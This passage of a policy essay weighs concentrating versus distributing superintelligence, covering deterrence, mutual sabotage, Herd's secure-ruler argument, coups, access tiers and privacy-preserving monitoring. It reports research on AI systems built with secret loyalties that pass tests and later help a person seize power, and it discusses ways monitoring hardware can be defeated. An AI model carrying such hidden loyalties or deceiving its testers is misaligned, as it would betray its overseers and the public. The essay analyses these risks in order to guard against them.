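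AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence nearly perfect. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. Even a deterrent that works can be dangerous if a government thinks it is about to fail. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and one that fears a disarming strike may fire early in a crisis.

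Repairs to the deterrent might come too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new ballistic-missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI compresses decades of research into a few years, an adversary could find a weakness long before the navy could build a different submarine.

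A leading state might try to reassure its rivals by making itself unable to strike first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers locks that would open a state's weapons only after an enemy attack, and others that would damage its own AI, weapons or financial systems if it attacked. Such a lock has to recognise a first strike, and states have a strong incentive to learn how to get around it. A lock that confines a weapon to a certain area has an easier task, because it only has to check the weapon's location. But the state could train new AI without locks, and its rivals would need a way to detect that.

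### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that applies before anyone has superintelligence. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each state knows the others can do this, none expects such an attempt to succeed.

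MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power can destroy the other. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think MAIM lacks most of what made that standoff effective. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't need all the same conditions because it is prevention rather than retaliation.

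| Condition in nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI improves gradually, so no step stands out | Fully automated AI research can be the line |
| A visible threat | States may hide projects or misjudge them | Large data centres are hard to hide, and AI companies' security is poor |
| A known attacker | AI could imitate another state's methods | Fear of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who would do it |
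| Retaliation that survives a first strike | Nobody knows what an AI attack could disable | Sabotage comes before the attack |
| Retaliation that works | The victim can rebuild or move its project | Delay and the cost of protection still slow the bid |

The replies are convincing on attribution and retaliation but weaker on whether sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state that ignores the threat risks losing only the programme it would lose anyway by giving in. Even with a 90 per cent chance of sabotage, racing leaves a 10 per cent chance of winning. To make that gamble unattractive, sabotage would have to do the state further harm, beyond the loss of the programme, equal to at least a ninth of the value of victory.

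Hendrycks and Khoja think the drawbacks of racing would be large enough to deter a state. It would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it would reveal its intentions and face harsher measures. A state that stopped would also gain something if its rivals stopped too. But a state that sabotages a rival also risks harsher measures in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering sabotage of an American data centre would have to weigh that risk, and the Americans, knowing this, might ignore its threats.

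Timing could also defeat the scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors with no human involvement. They expect a recursion to take months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares the scheme with an earlier proposal that states should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. Both depend on outsiders being able to observe some level of progress and interrupt it in time. If a rival takes two months to detect a recursion and another month to agree on a response, a two-week recursion would finish before the rival could act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could support an earlier red line.

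Even where MAIM works, it only postpones superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states have a more reliable arrangement. MAIM also depends on keeping the strongest models in a few hands, because a government can threaten the data centres of two or three rivals but can't make the same threat against a million people running published models on their own machines. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want one state to have a monopoly either. They expect that trying to gain one would provoke sabotage or war, and warn that success could produce a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove.

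### Herd's case for a secure ruler

Herd accepts more concentration than that. He thinks that giving very few people, or even one person, power over superintelligence may be the least bad option, though he doesn't call it safe. He would prefer to slow or pause development, and says that he would be undecided between concentrating and spreading the technology if there were no danger of AI escaping human control. That danger counts against spreading it, because when more owners are rushing, there are more chances for one of them to build a system that nobody can control.

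Herd argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that rulers have done terrible things mainly because they needed money, feared their rivals or believed bad advice. Kings could lose their thrones and have their families killed. Flatterers hid mistakes from dictators, and some of the worst disasters, such as the famines under Mao, owed more to incompetence than to malice. In his view, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would face no threats and would hear the truth when they asked for it, and making everyone rich would cost them almost nothing. He expects an ordinary, mildly kind person to become kinder over decades of such security and honest criticism.

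He puts the chance of a good or very good result at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible person gaining control at 1 to 10 per cent. He thinks fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, but the second range goes as high as 10 per cent partly because he thinks such people are more common among the powerful. These figures are judgements, and he says he looked for better evidence and found none. He describes his support from psychology as indirect, and nobody has studied people with absolute and secure power, because nobody has ever had it. He says all he knows about Russian serfdom, one of his historical examples, comes from asking two AI models.

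The estimate also assumes that the assistant is honest and obedient and that the ruler has already won, which leaves aside the violent struggle for power that Herd accepts could come first. It also covers only one ruler. If each ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being horrible, the chance that at least one of ten successive rulers is horrible is about 40 per cent. Herd avoids this problem by supposing that the ruler keeps power for as long as they want, perhaps for centuries, but a bad ruler could then stay just as long.

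A commenter on the post called the evidence "wishful thinking", arguing that someone who tortures people for profit is already evil and doesn't become good when the profit disappears. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to the ruler, and that an average ruler needs only slightly more empathy than sadism for people to live well. That answers the objection for an average ruler, but doesn't show that the person who wins power would be average.

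### Rulers who no longer need anybody

Herd developed his argument in a debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it, and for about a month the two revised their statements in response to each other. Cousin_it thinks how rulers treat people depends mainly on how much more power they have than those people. His chief example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the people of the Congo horribly. This is a good comparison because the ruler's character is the same in both cases. In Belgium Leopold had to deal with a parliament, while the Congo was his personal property until Belgium took it from him in 1908.

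Herd can reply that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with robots wouldn't need forced labour. Cousin_it answers that people a ruler doesn't need may fare even worse. The early United States had little need for the labour of Native Americans, and took their land. A ruler who was kind to his favourites might still get rid of everybody else, or force a religion or an ideology on them. Honest advice wouldn't necessarily help either, because rulers tend to want agreement. Cousin_it notes that the American government had recently demanded that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it.

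*The Intelligence Curse* gives a more general reason for worry. Oil-rich states can often pay their soldiers and officials without taxing ordinary people, so they have less reason to educate or listen to them. AI could put every government in this position. If machines do the work and the fighting, people can no longer halt the economy by striking or the army by mutinying. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, but it already had strong institutions. Its example suggests that checks on a government have to be in place before it stops needing its people.

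Herd agrees that rulers' dependence on the people they govern has restrained them in the past. He thinks generosity will replace that dependence because it will take so little of a ruler's wealth. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the ruler gave away 1 per cent, everyone else would together have ten times today's total output. But the ruler could stop giving at any time, and nobody could force them to continue. Cousin_it adds that several competing rulers might be unable to give away even 1 per cent, since those who put everything into the competition would tend to win.

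Cousin_it and Herd disagree less than they seem to. Cousin_it mostly argues against handing AI to an elite, and Herd mostly argues against giving everyone an AI that could take over the world. One could accept both arguments, and both writers would rather not build obedient superintelligence at all.

### How a small group could take a country

A future ruler would first have to gain power, and AI might make that easier. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI may soon outdo the best humans at weapons design, military control, persuasion, political strategy and hacking. A tiny group, or one person, could then have extreme control over how these systems work and what they do. AI workers could also replace the soldiers, clerks and technicians that coups have always needed, any of whom might warn somebody or refuse to take part.

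Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three main dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI systems that do the work of government or the army might be loyal to the head of the institution instead of to the law. Somebody might also build secret loyalties into a system, which would behave normally in tests but later help that person seize power. If the system helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the AI abilities most useful for seizing power, while their opponents had only older systems.

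This matters for Herd's estimate because a person who gained sole control through a coup would have been willing to deceive colleagues and use force, and so would not be typical of the public or even of politicians. Herd agrees that competition for power favours worse people and makes them worse, but he expects secure power to improve them later. If he is wrong about that, how the ruler came to power matters a great deal.

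Restricting access to the strongest AI would mean fewer people could attempt a coup, but each would face weaker opposition. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing powerful systems among several institutions that can check each other, having outsiders test the systems for secret loyalties, and training them to refuse to help with coups. These measures would make restriction less dangerous.

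### Who can stop the holder

Arrangements that restrict the strongest AI to a few hands differ enormously in how much unchecked power they create. The useful way to compare them is by who could stop a harmful order once someone has given it.

| Who controls the strongest AI | Who could stop a harmful order | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | Nobody, unless the AI refuses | The ruler retrains the AI |
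| A small group | The other members | A majority agrees, or one member takes sole control |
| One state | Courts, legislators, voters and officials who won't obey | AI replaces the officials, so court orders need nobody's obedience but the leader's |
| An international body | Member governments that can withhold money, chips or permission | The members deadlock, or the host country seizes the machines |

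Only the first of these is authoritarian control by design. Herd thinks a small group would be safer than one person, especially if its AI were built so that no member could gain from a struggle with the others. The group would be considerably safer if its members were independent. If each of five people had a 10 per cent chance of being horrible, the top of Herd's range, and they decided by majority, the chance that at least three were horrible would be about 0.9 per cent. But people who had seized power together would probably resemble each other, so the true figure could be much closer to 10 per cent than to 1.

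A democratic state has many more people who can object. At present, a president who loses in court usually has to obey, partly because officials and soldiers might follow the court instead. If those officials were AI systems that take orders from the president, nobody would carry out the court's rulings. The state could keep its constitution but lose most of its checks within a few years, without any event that looked like a coup. Its domestic checks would also do little to protect foreigners, who can't vote there.

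An international body could protect people in more countries, but only if its members could stop it. A treaty vote gives France little control if the machines are in Nevada under an American general's command. France would have a real check if it supplied part of the hardware or held one of several keys needed to run the AI. However, each additional key also makes it easier to block a necessary action, such as an urgent response to an epidemic. An international body also needs the agreement of states that now compete with each other. Until they agree, the practical choice is among companies and national governments.

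### Access by tier in 2026

Companies and governments already restrict some abilities of the strongest models, though the restrictions are mild and mostly temporary. Anthropic offers one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 is for general customers and has safeguards against dangerous uses, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a restricted group. In their June 2026 system card, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

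OpenAI similarly split access to one set of skills. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Ordinary paying customers get a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests but keeps the model's other abilities. OpenAI says it plans to loosen the limits for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

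Governments can restrict a model more abruptly. Herd treats the government's shutdown of Fable as a sign that the strongest systems are unlikely to stay widely available once they can invent weapons. But the suspension was temporary, and Anthropic released an updated version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The episode shows that a government can make a widely sold model unavailable, though it is poor evidence that a government could keep one unavailable for years.

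These arrangements are far from the concentration that Herd describes, because general customers still use much the same model as the selected users and several companies compete for them. They do, however, let a private company decide which organisations get the most dangerous abilities. A bank or hospital that the company turns down can wait, buy from a rival or complain to its government. If only one company had such a model, its choice of users could determine who was able to defend themselves, and the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear would be much closer.

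Tiers also lose their effect as open-weight models catch up. If that takes four months to a year, the selected users have only a temporary lead, and a permanent restriction would again require inspections and limits on chips.

### Weaker assistants as a counterweight

A compromise would give the strongest AI to a few accountable holders and give everyone else assistants good enough to help them resist abuse. Cousin_it values small AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to power. Herd compares this resistance to the argument that an armed population deters tyranny because civilians with rifles can make oppression harder, even though they can't defeat an army.

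He doubts that the comparison holds for superintelligence. Resistance has often worked by inspiring others to join or by persuading soldiers to stop shooting. A ruler with superhuman propaganda could hide or discredit the people who resist, and robot soldiers wouldn't respond to their appeals. He also points out that a leading AI could use the same defensive power that prevents attacks by everyone else to conquer them.

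Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, in which a flaw is useless to an attacker once the defender has found it, roughly illustrates the imbalance. Suppose each side's systems have 100 flaws, and the holder's AI finds 90 in any system it searches while the public's assistants find 50. The holder can then exploit 90 × (100 − 50) / 100 = 45 flaws in the public's systems, and the public can exploit 50 × (100 − 90) / 100 = 5 in the holder's. The public can still attack, but the holder has nine times as many flaws to use. The holder would probably also have far more computing power and could run many more copies of its AI.

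Weaker assistants would be much more useful while the holders still depended on other people. They could check budgets and contracts for signs that officials were putting military systems under one person's control. They could also help journalists check official claims, prepare court cases, and help a legislature write tests for secret loyalties. The assistants could do this without being able to defeat the strongest AI, but it would only help if courts and voters could act on the findings and the government had to obey them.

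The permitted level also has to be high enough for this but too low for building weapons of mass destruction or designing a stronger AI. Nobody knows whether such a level exists. Auditing a budget probably takes much less ability than inventing a weapon, so assistants well below the dangerous level may be able to serve as watchdogs. But defending a city against a superintelligence may take more ability than inventing a weapon, in which case no assistant could be both strong enough to do it and safe to give to everyone. Herd himself thinks that wide access to AI somewhat stronger than today's open models, but too weak to pose these dangers, might make the world safer.

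## Whether stability requires giving up freedom

Several of the arrangements for preventing mass destruction have to cover nearly everyone, and the more completely they do so, the more power they give to whoever runs them. Herd thinks that if many people had AI able to invent weapons, only some sort of panopticon could prevent destruction. He adds that this would concentrate ultimate power again, which would defeat the purpose of distributing the AI.

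### The dilemma in four steps

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. If nearly everyone can direct a superintelligent assistant, the hazard stays low only if limits on dangerous use have practically no exceptions.
2. Limits without exceptions require monitoring everywhere.
3. Whoever can monitor everywhere holds decisive power over everyone else.
4. If somebody holds decisive power over everyone else, access is distributed in name only.

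If all four are true, no world can be stable in the sense used here, because every world would have either a high hazard or no real distribution of access.

Premise 1 overstates how complete the limits must be. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 dangerous users would cause an average of five successful attacks in fifty years, and lowering the risk to about 5 per cent means cutting that average to 0.05. If limits were the only protection and worked perfectly on everyone they covered, they could miss 1 per cent of the dangerous users and still meet that target. If clean air and better software also made every attack ten times less likely to succeed, the limits could miss 10 per cent. If these defences made attacks a hundred times less likely to succeed, the world could meet the target without limits. So the premise is true only if a cheap means of devastation exists and defences against it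 are weak.

Premise 2 depends on what inspectors would have to watch. As long as the strongest models need thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can watch factories and data centres and leave homes alone. Herd expects this to become harder, because computing and manufacturing will both need less space and may spread underground, under the sea and into orbit. Inspectors would then have to know what each small site was doing. This is plausible for computing, but it may not be true of every weapon. Physicists have known how to enrich uranium for over eighty years, and doing so still requires a plant that is hard to hide.

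Premise 3 conflates seeing what people do, deciding what counts as a violation, and using force. A hotel with a smoke detector in every bedroom learns almost nothing about its guests, because the detectors reveal only smoke. A body that watched everybody on video could blackmail them even if it had no police, but it would have much less to use against them if it learned only whether each person was making a weapon. The premise is true of Bostrom's panopticon, where the same organisation views the recordings and sends the police, but it may not be true of narrower systems.

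Premise 4 is true of authoritarian control. If an opposition party's assistants stop working a week before the election, the party does not have useful access, even if the assistants worked perfectly for the previous ten years. The premise would be false of a body that could cut people off only for a short list of reasons and had to prove its case to someone independent. But such a body wouldn't hold decisive power, so the real disagreement is about premise 3.

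The argument therefore does not prove that people must choose between freedom and survival. Premises 1 and 2 depend largely on what technology turns out to allow, while premise 3 depends much more on how people design the monitoring. For that reason, most attempts to escape the dilemma start with premise 3.

### Objections to paying the price

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in "Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World" that even if surveillance were the only general protection, a global surveillance state would be a bad choice for someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe.

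Tabarrok's main reason is that the state could do its job only while it stayed in power. Whatever its founders intended, it would have a motive to suppress anyone who might remove it. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can require the same means. Tabarrok expects such a state to crush dissent, find scapegoats and hold back harmless inventions that might create a rival class, as trade and industry once did in feudal Europe. It would also want dangerous technology for itself. Bostrom acknowledges that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons to deter anyone from breaking away, and the panopticon needs an AI that watches all of humanity.

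Tabarrok also doubts that a state able to prevent a disaster would do so. Governments have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet most rich countries pay them because the few people who benefit care a great deal. Restrictions can also bind the wrong people. He says that if the United Nations banned a cheaper laser method of enriching uranium, General Electric and Hitachi would obey and North Korea might not.

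The historical part of this case is strong. Rulers inflicted many of the worst massacres and famines on people within their own borders. Tabarrok concedes that none quite reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's people, but they came closer than anything else has. The comparison with subsidies is weaker, because ministers lose nothing by wasting money on farmers but could die of an engineered plague they let spread.

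His alternative is to invent faster and on more fronts, so that the antidote to each dangerous technology is more likely to arrive in time. A reader rightly objected that discovering an antidote doesn't put it in place. As with any other defence, people would still have to pay for it and deploy it in time, so faster invention alone would offer only limited protection.

The economist Robin Hanson answered Bostrom in a 2018 blog post that shares the paper's title, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said little about the downsides of stronger governance because they are already well known. Hanson thinks this makes the comparison lopsided, since anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in the far future should also look for new dangers. He also doubts the common claim, which underlies the worry, that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. He has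 never seen a data series that shows it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, as finding no strong trend in the damage small actors do. By one index of lethality per dollar, the AK-47 and the nuclear bomb are about equal.

The lack of a trend is a good reason to distrust claims that the world is already becoming vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about superintelligent assistants, because all the available data predate them. A reader of Hanson's post also pointed out that someone who steals a weapon doesn't have to pay the cost of building it.

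Hanson's broader worry is that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against rewriting a law to fit one extreme case, and he thinks the warning may also apply to policy built around unlikely disasters. For every extreme story that favours more governance, somebody can tell another that favours less, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. He would rather improve governments' abilities in general. But in a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he sees a danger in that too. He had long feared that a world government might rot or drive civilisation to ruin, and he now worries most about one that works well but has bad values.

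Bryan Caplan, also an economist, asked on the economics site Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian regimes died quickly for a deep reason or by luck. He argued that a regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, though, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to them or fall behind, and this exposure weakens their belief. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve this succession problem and political movement towards world government.

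Superintelligent assistants could help with succession by testing a candidate's loyalty, or make a successor unnecessary by continuing to carry out a dead ruler's instructions. They could also supply inventions that a closed society would once have had to learn from its neighbours. If a global authority with no neighbours controlled them, both pressures that Caplan describes would be gone.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he says the figure involves a lot of guesswork. He also warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for creating a world government.

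Even a milder world government would remove one of the oldest protections against bad rule. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people could no longer "vote with their feet", because there would be nowhere to go. A global monitoring system would have the same problem even if an ordinary democracy ran it, because someone it wrongly listed as dangerous couldn't escape the mistake by moving abroad.

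### Bostrom's answers

Bostrom accepts much of this. He says that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a bad enough ideology captured it, nobody might ever be allowed to try an alternative. He also thinks it could seem less legitimate than a national government and be more prone to bureaucratic decay. But he disputes whether these dangers settle the matter.

One of his replies is that his argument supports only the policing of acts that nearly everyone opposes and the ability to resolve conflicts between states that could end in devastation. It doesn't support a world body that regulates farming or speech. This is a fair account of his argument, but the equipment could be used more widely, because a camera that can record somebody growing a pathogen can also record who came to a political meeting.

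He also thinks that people who are highly suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions. That is probably true of most people, but it doesn't help much before the first disaster, when they would have to trust someone's claim that nothing else could prevent it.

His best reply is that a surveillance project could raise the risk of totalitarianism and still be better than the likely alternative. If the public would demand surveillance after an attack anyway, a system designed carefully beforehand might prevent a careless one built in a panic. The project should then be compared with that later system, not with a world without surveillance. He says that even if the project made tyranny somewhat more likely overall, protection against mass destruction might be worth it.

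The reply assumes that the calm project would stay careful. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police can switch on only with a warrant, a system Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Officials might respect the warrant rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be there for the first government that wanted to abuse them.

One of Tabarrok's readers suggested that very strong surveillance might be needed only during an unusually dangerous period, until better protection was ready. Tabarrok answered that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether governments would give up such powers on schedule. Anyone who doubts that they would has to treat surveillance as permanent from the first year, rather than as a burdensome but temporary precaution.

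### A model with two disasters

A small model shows how much depends on that disagreement. Every number in it is invented, and it is only an illustration. Let s be the strength of monitoring, from 0 for none to 1 for monitoring of everyone all the time. Suppose the yearly hazards are

devastation = 0.1 × exp(−5s)

irreversible tyranny = 0.02 × s

Without monitoring, devastation has a hazard of 10 per cent a year and tyranny none. Each step up in monitoring prevents fewer attacks than the last, because the easiest plots to detect go first, but adds the same amount to the hazard of tyranny. The total is lowest where one more unit of monitoring adds as much tyranny as it removes devastation:

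0.5 × exp(−5s) = 0.02, so s = ln(25) / 5 ≈ 0.64

At that point the hazards are 0.4 per cent a year for devastation and about 1.3 per cent for tyranny. The chance of at least one within fifty years is 1 − exp(−50 × 0.0169), or about 57 per cent. So even the best possible choice leads to disaster more often than not, and in about three out of four of those cases tyranny comes first.

Now suppose that better design cuts the tyranny hazard tenfold, to 0.002 × s. The formula for the best s then gives 1.1, which is more monitoring than the scale allows, so the best choice is full monitoring:

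| Monitoring strength s | Fifty-year risk, original tyranny hazard | Fifty-year risk, tyranny hazard cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 37% |
| 0.64 | 57% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 58% | 18% |
| 1 | 64% | 12.5% |

With the original hazard, the figures hardly differ for s between 0.5 and 1, so the exact amount of surveillance in that range matters little. Weakening the link between surveillance and tyranny helps far more than any choice of s. Even so, 12.5 per cent is well above the 5 per cent target used in earlier examples.

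The tyranny figure is the easiest to challenge. If Caplan's 5 per cent is spread evenly over a thousand years, the risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 400 times lower than the model's hazard at full monitoring. With his rate instead, full monitoring would reduce the fifty-year risk to about 3.6 per cent. But his estimate covers all the futures he considers likely, most of which presumably don't involve everyone wearing a camera, and nobody has an estimate for a world that does.

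Above all, the model counts the two disasters as equally bad. People who agree on every probability can still want opposite policies if they disagree about how bad tyranny is compared with devastation. Suppose tyranny is w times as bad, and the aim is to minimize the weighted yearly hazard. With the original numbers, the best s is then ln(25/w) / 5. If tyranny is ten times as bad, the best s is about 0.18. If it is more than 25 times as bad, no monitoring is best, and if it is less than about a sixth as bad, full monitoring is best.

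Neither ranking is obviously right. Devastation, as Bostrom defines it, could mean anything from 1.2 billion deaths with recovery within a few generations to extinction. A tyranny that lasted ten thousand years would affect far more people than a devastation followed by recovery, but how bad it was would depend on the tyrant. The model also includes only irreversible tyrannies, and a dictatorship that people could overthrow after twenty years would be much less bad.

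The two hazards are also separate in the model. Real tyrannies kill people and create enemies, so more monitoring might not lower the hazard of devastation as steadily as it does in the formula. Too little monitoring can also lead to tyranny, because frightened survivors of an attack may hand power to a dictator. This is Bostrom's point about timing, and adding it to the model would favour somewhat more monitoring in advance.

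### Monitoring that reveals less

"Which Future?" looks for ways to make the world stable while giving up less freedom. Nielsen observes that most successful safety work, including fire safety, aviation and the control of nuclear materials, has involved some kind of surveillance. But surveillance gives people power over those they watch. He wants systems with humane values built into the design, so that technology or even the laws of nature enforce the limits. A trusted authority would be a single point of failure, and he calls relying on one a recipe for authoritarianism. On whether such systems are possible, he answers "Not with current understanding", though he finds several ideas promising. He adds that governments are gradually adopting surveillance anyway in response to crises, often with systems that law enforcement designed.

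Encrypted screening of DNA orders is the closest to ordinary use. Ordinary screening asks customers to let somebody else see valuable designs. It also needs a list of dangerous sequences, which would be useful to an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening service that Baum and colleagues described in 2024, hides both. In simplified form, the seller's computer turns each short piece of the order into a number h and disguises it by raising it to a random power r. Servers that hold a secret key k raise the result to the power k without learning what h was. The seller's computer then undoes its own disguise:

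h → h^r → h^(rk) → h^k

The final number works as a fingerprint of the piece, and the service compares it with the fingerprints of dangerous sequences. The customer's design stays private, and the seller never sees the list of dangerous sequences. Several servers each hold part of the key, so none can make fingerprints alone. Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China.

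The seller learns that an order matches a hazard, and little else. Outsiders can't read the list of hazards, so the people who keep it could add a harmless sequence to obstruct a competitor or a disfavoured line of research. Customers would notice the refusals and could complain, which would limit this abuse. It is hard to see how anyone could use such a system to rule a country. But the system can't stop an attacker who buys from a seller that doesn't use it.

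Inspecting nuclear warheads raises a similar difficulty. An inspector wants to know that an object is a real warhead before it is dismantled, but a close look would reveal how to build one. In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. A machine fires neutrons through the object into detectors. Before the test, the country that owns the warhead secretly preloads each detector with a count, chosen so that testing a real warhead would bring the detector to an agreed total.

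Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets through 3,000 neutrons. The owner preloads the detector with 2,000, so a genuine warhead brings it to 5,000, apart from random variation. A dummy that lets through 2,500 brings it to only 4,500 and fails. The inspector sees 5,000 for every genuine warhead and so learns nothing about what is inside. The owner could cheat by preloading 2,500 in the detector meant for the dummy. But the inspector decides at random which detector goes behind the dummy and which goes behind a warhead already known to be genuine, so the cheating is caught half the time. The chance of it going undetected through ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

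Philippe and colleagues tested the method in 2016 on blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. It gives the inspecting country almost no new power over the inspected one, which makes it easier to accept. But it checks only the objects the owner presents, so a state that kept twenty warheads in an undeclared tunnel would pass every test.

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system worked, and each official would receive only the facts that the task required, with names and other details removed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is very effective at its official purpose and still somewhat resistant to abuse. He says that whether anybody would build it that way is a separate question.

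Nobody has built such a system to look for weapons of mass destruction, but contact tracing during the Covid pandemic offers a useful comparison. Apple and Google designed a system in which phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. When somebody tested positive, software on each phone checked whether it had recently been near that person's phone. Health authorities never received a list of who had met whom, so no later government could get one from them. Users still had to trust Apple and Google a good deal, because the companies could have changed the software.

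Singapore's app, TraceTogether, kept records that the authorities could retrieve. The government had said it would use them only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain them for criminal investigations. After an outcry, a new law limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. The officials may well have had good reasons, but the episode supports Nielsen's preference for technical limits, because the government's promise lasted less than a year and the other design kept no central record that the police could have obtained.

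All these systems look for something that people can specify beforehand, such as a sequence, a neutron count or a code. A general defence against mass destruction would have to recognise dangerous plans that nobody has described yet, which takes judgement. Herd suggests that AI systems could supply that judgement. Dedicated monitoring AIs, which the public could verify, would see the private information and answer questions about security, but would not reveal anything that would allow an abuse of power. Encryption would spread control of these AIs among many parties.

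Engineers have built some of the parts. Since 2024 Apple has run certain AI requests on servers whose software it publishes for outside researchers to inspect, and its phones send data only to servers that can prove they run a published version. Such proofs depend on secrets inside the chips. In 2025 researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract such secrets from Intel and AMD processors, in an attack they called TEE.fail. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a government hosting the monitoring computers would have.

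Proving which program is running also doesn't prove that its judgement is good. If its makers had built in a secret loyalty, the program would still pass the identity check. Publishing the whole model would help people search for such flaws, but it would also let an attacker test plans on a private copy until one passed. A compromise would be to let rival groups of inspectors study the model in a secure building and publish only a fingerprint of it, so that anybody could check that the approved version was in use.

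Whoever chose the questions would have the most power. Such an AI could answer "Is anybody in this city organising a strike?" as easily as "Is anybody in this city making a pathogen?", so the list of questions would have to be short, public and hard to change. Even then, each alarm would open somebody's life to human investigators. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a million innocent people in a billion would lose their privacy. That would be much better than Bostrom's panopticon, where an officer can look at anyone, but a million is still a lot of people, and an unscrupulous operator would want to use false alarms to investigate journalists.

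### Keys, courts and expiry dates

Encryption can also divide the authority to act. In secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, a computer splits a key into n parts so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing. In the simplest case, where k is 2, the key is the value at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point leaves every value possible.

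The internet already depends on a scheme of this sort. ICANN protects the main key for the internet's address system at two sites. Each site has seven outside volunteers, and at least three of them must take part before anyone can use the equipment there. A monitoring system could similarly require several parts of a key before anyone could identify a person in a recording or switch off an assistant.

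Choosing k means trading abuse against paralysis. Suppose there are seven keyholders. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt when somebody proposes an abuse, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency:

| Keys required, out of seven | Chance that an abuse succeeds | Chance that a necessary action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
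| 4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 52% |

Requiring four keys works well in the example only because the holders are assumed to fail independently. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one event, such as a coup or a flaw in software they all use, corrupts all seven at once, the chance of abuse is at least 5 per cent however many keys are required. Seven departments of one government would therefore be little safer than a single keyholder. Rival states, an opposition party and a court would be much harder to corrupt together, though they would also be more likely to refuse when they should agree. The keys also restrict only systems that can't work without them, so if the police can attach their own cameras to the same poles, they can watch people without the holders' consent.

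Courts divide authority by law instead of mathematics. A judge can weigh circumstances that no rule foresaw and order compensation for people the system harmed. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents shows how weak this check can become in secret. Its judges normally heard only the government's side, and the people under surveillance seldom found out. According to the Justice Department's annual reports, the court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012. Rejections alone understate its scrutiny, since its presiding judge said it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications during three months of 2013.

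A court for a global monitoring system would have the same problem unless somebody argued the other side in every case and the target eventually learned about it. Monitoring for weapons could mostly meet both conditions, because the need for secrecy usually ends once the police have found a weapon or found nothing. The court's orders would also have to take effect without the cooperation of the people it ruled against. For example, if a judge held one of the keys needed to open a recording, nobody could open it until the judge agreed.

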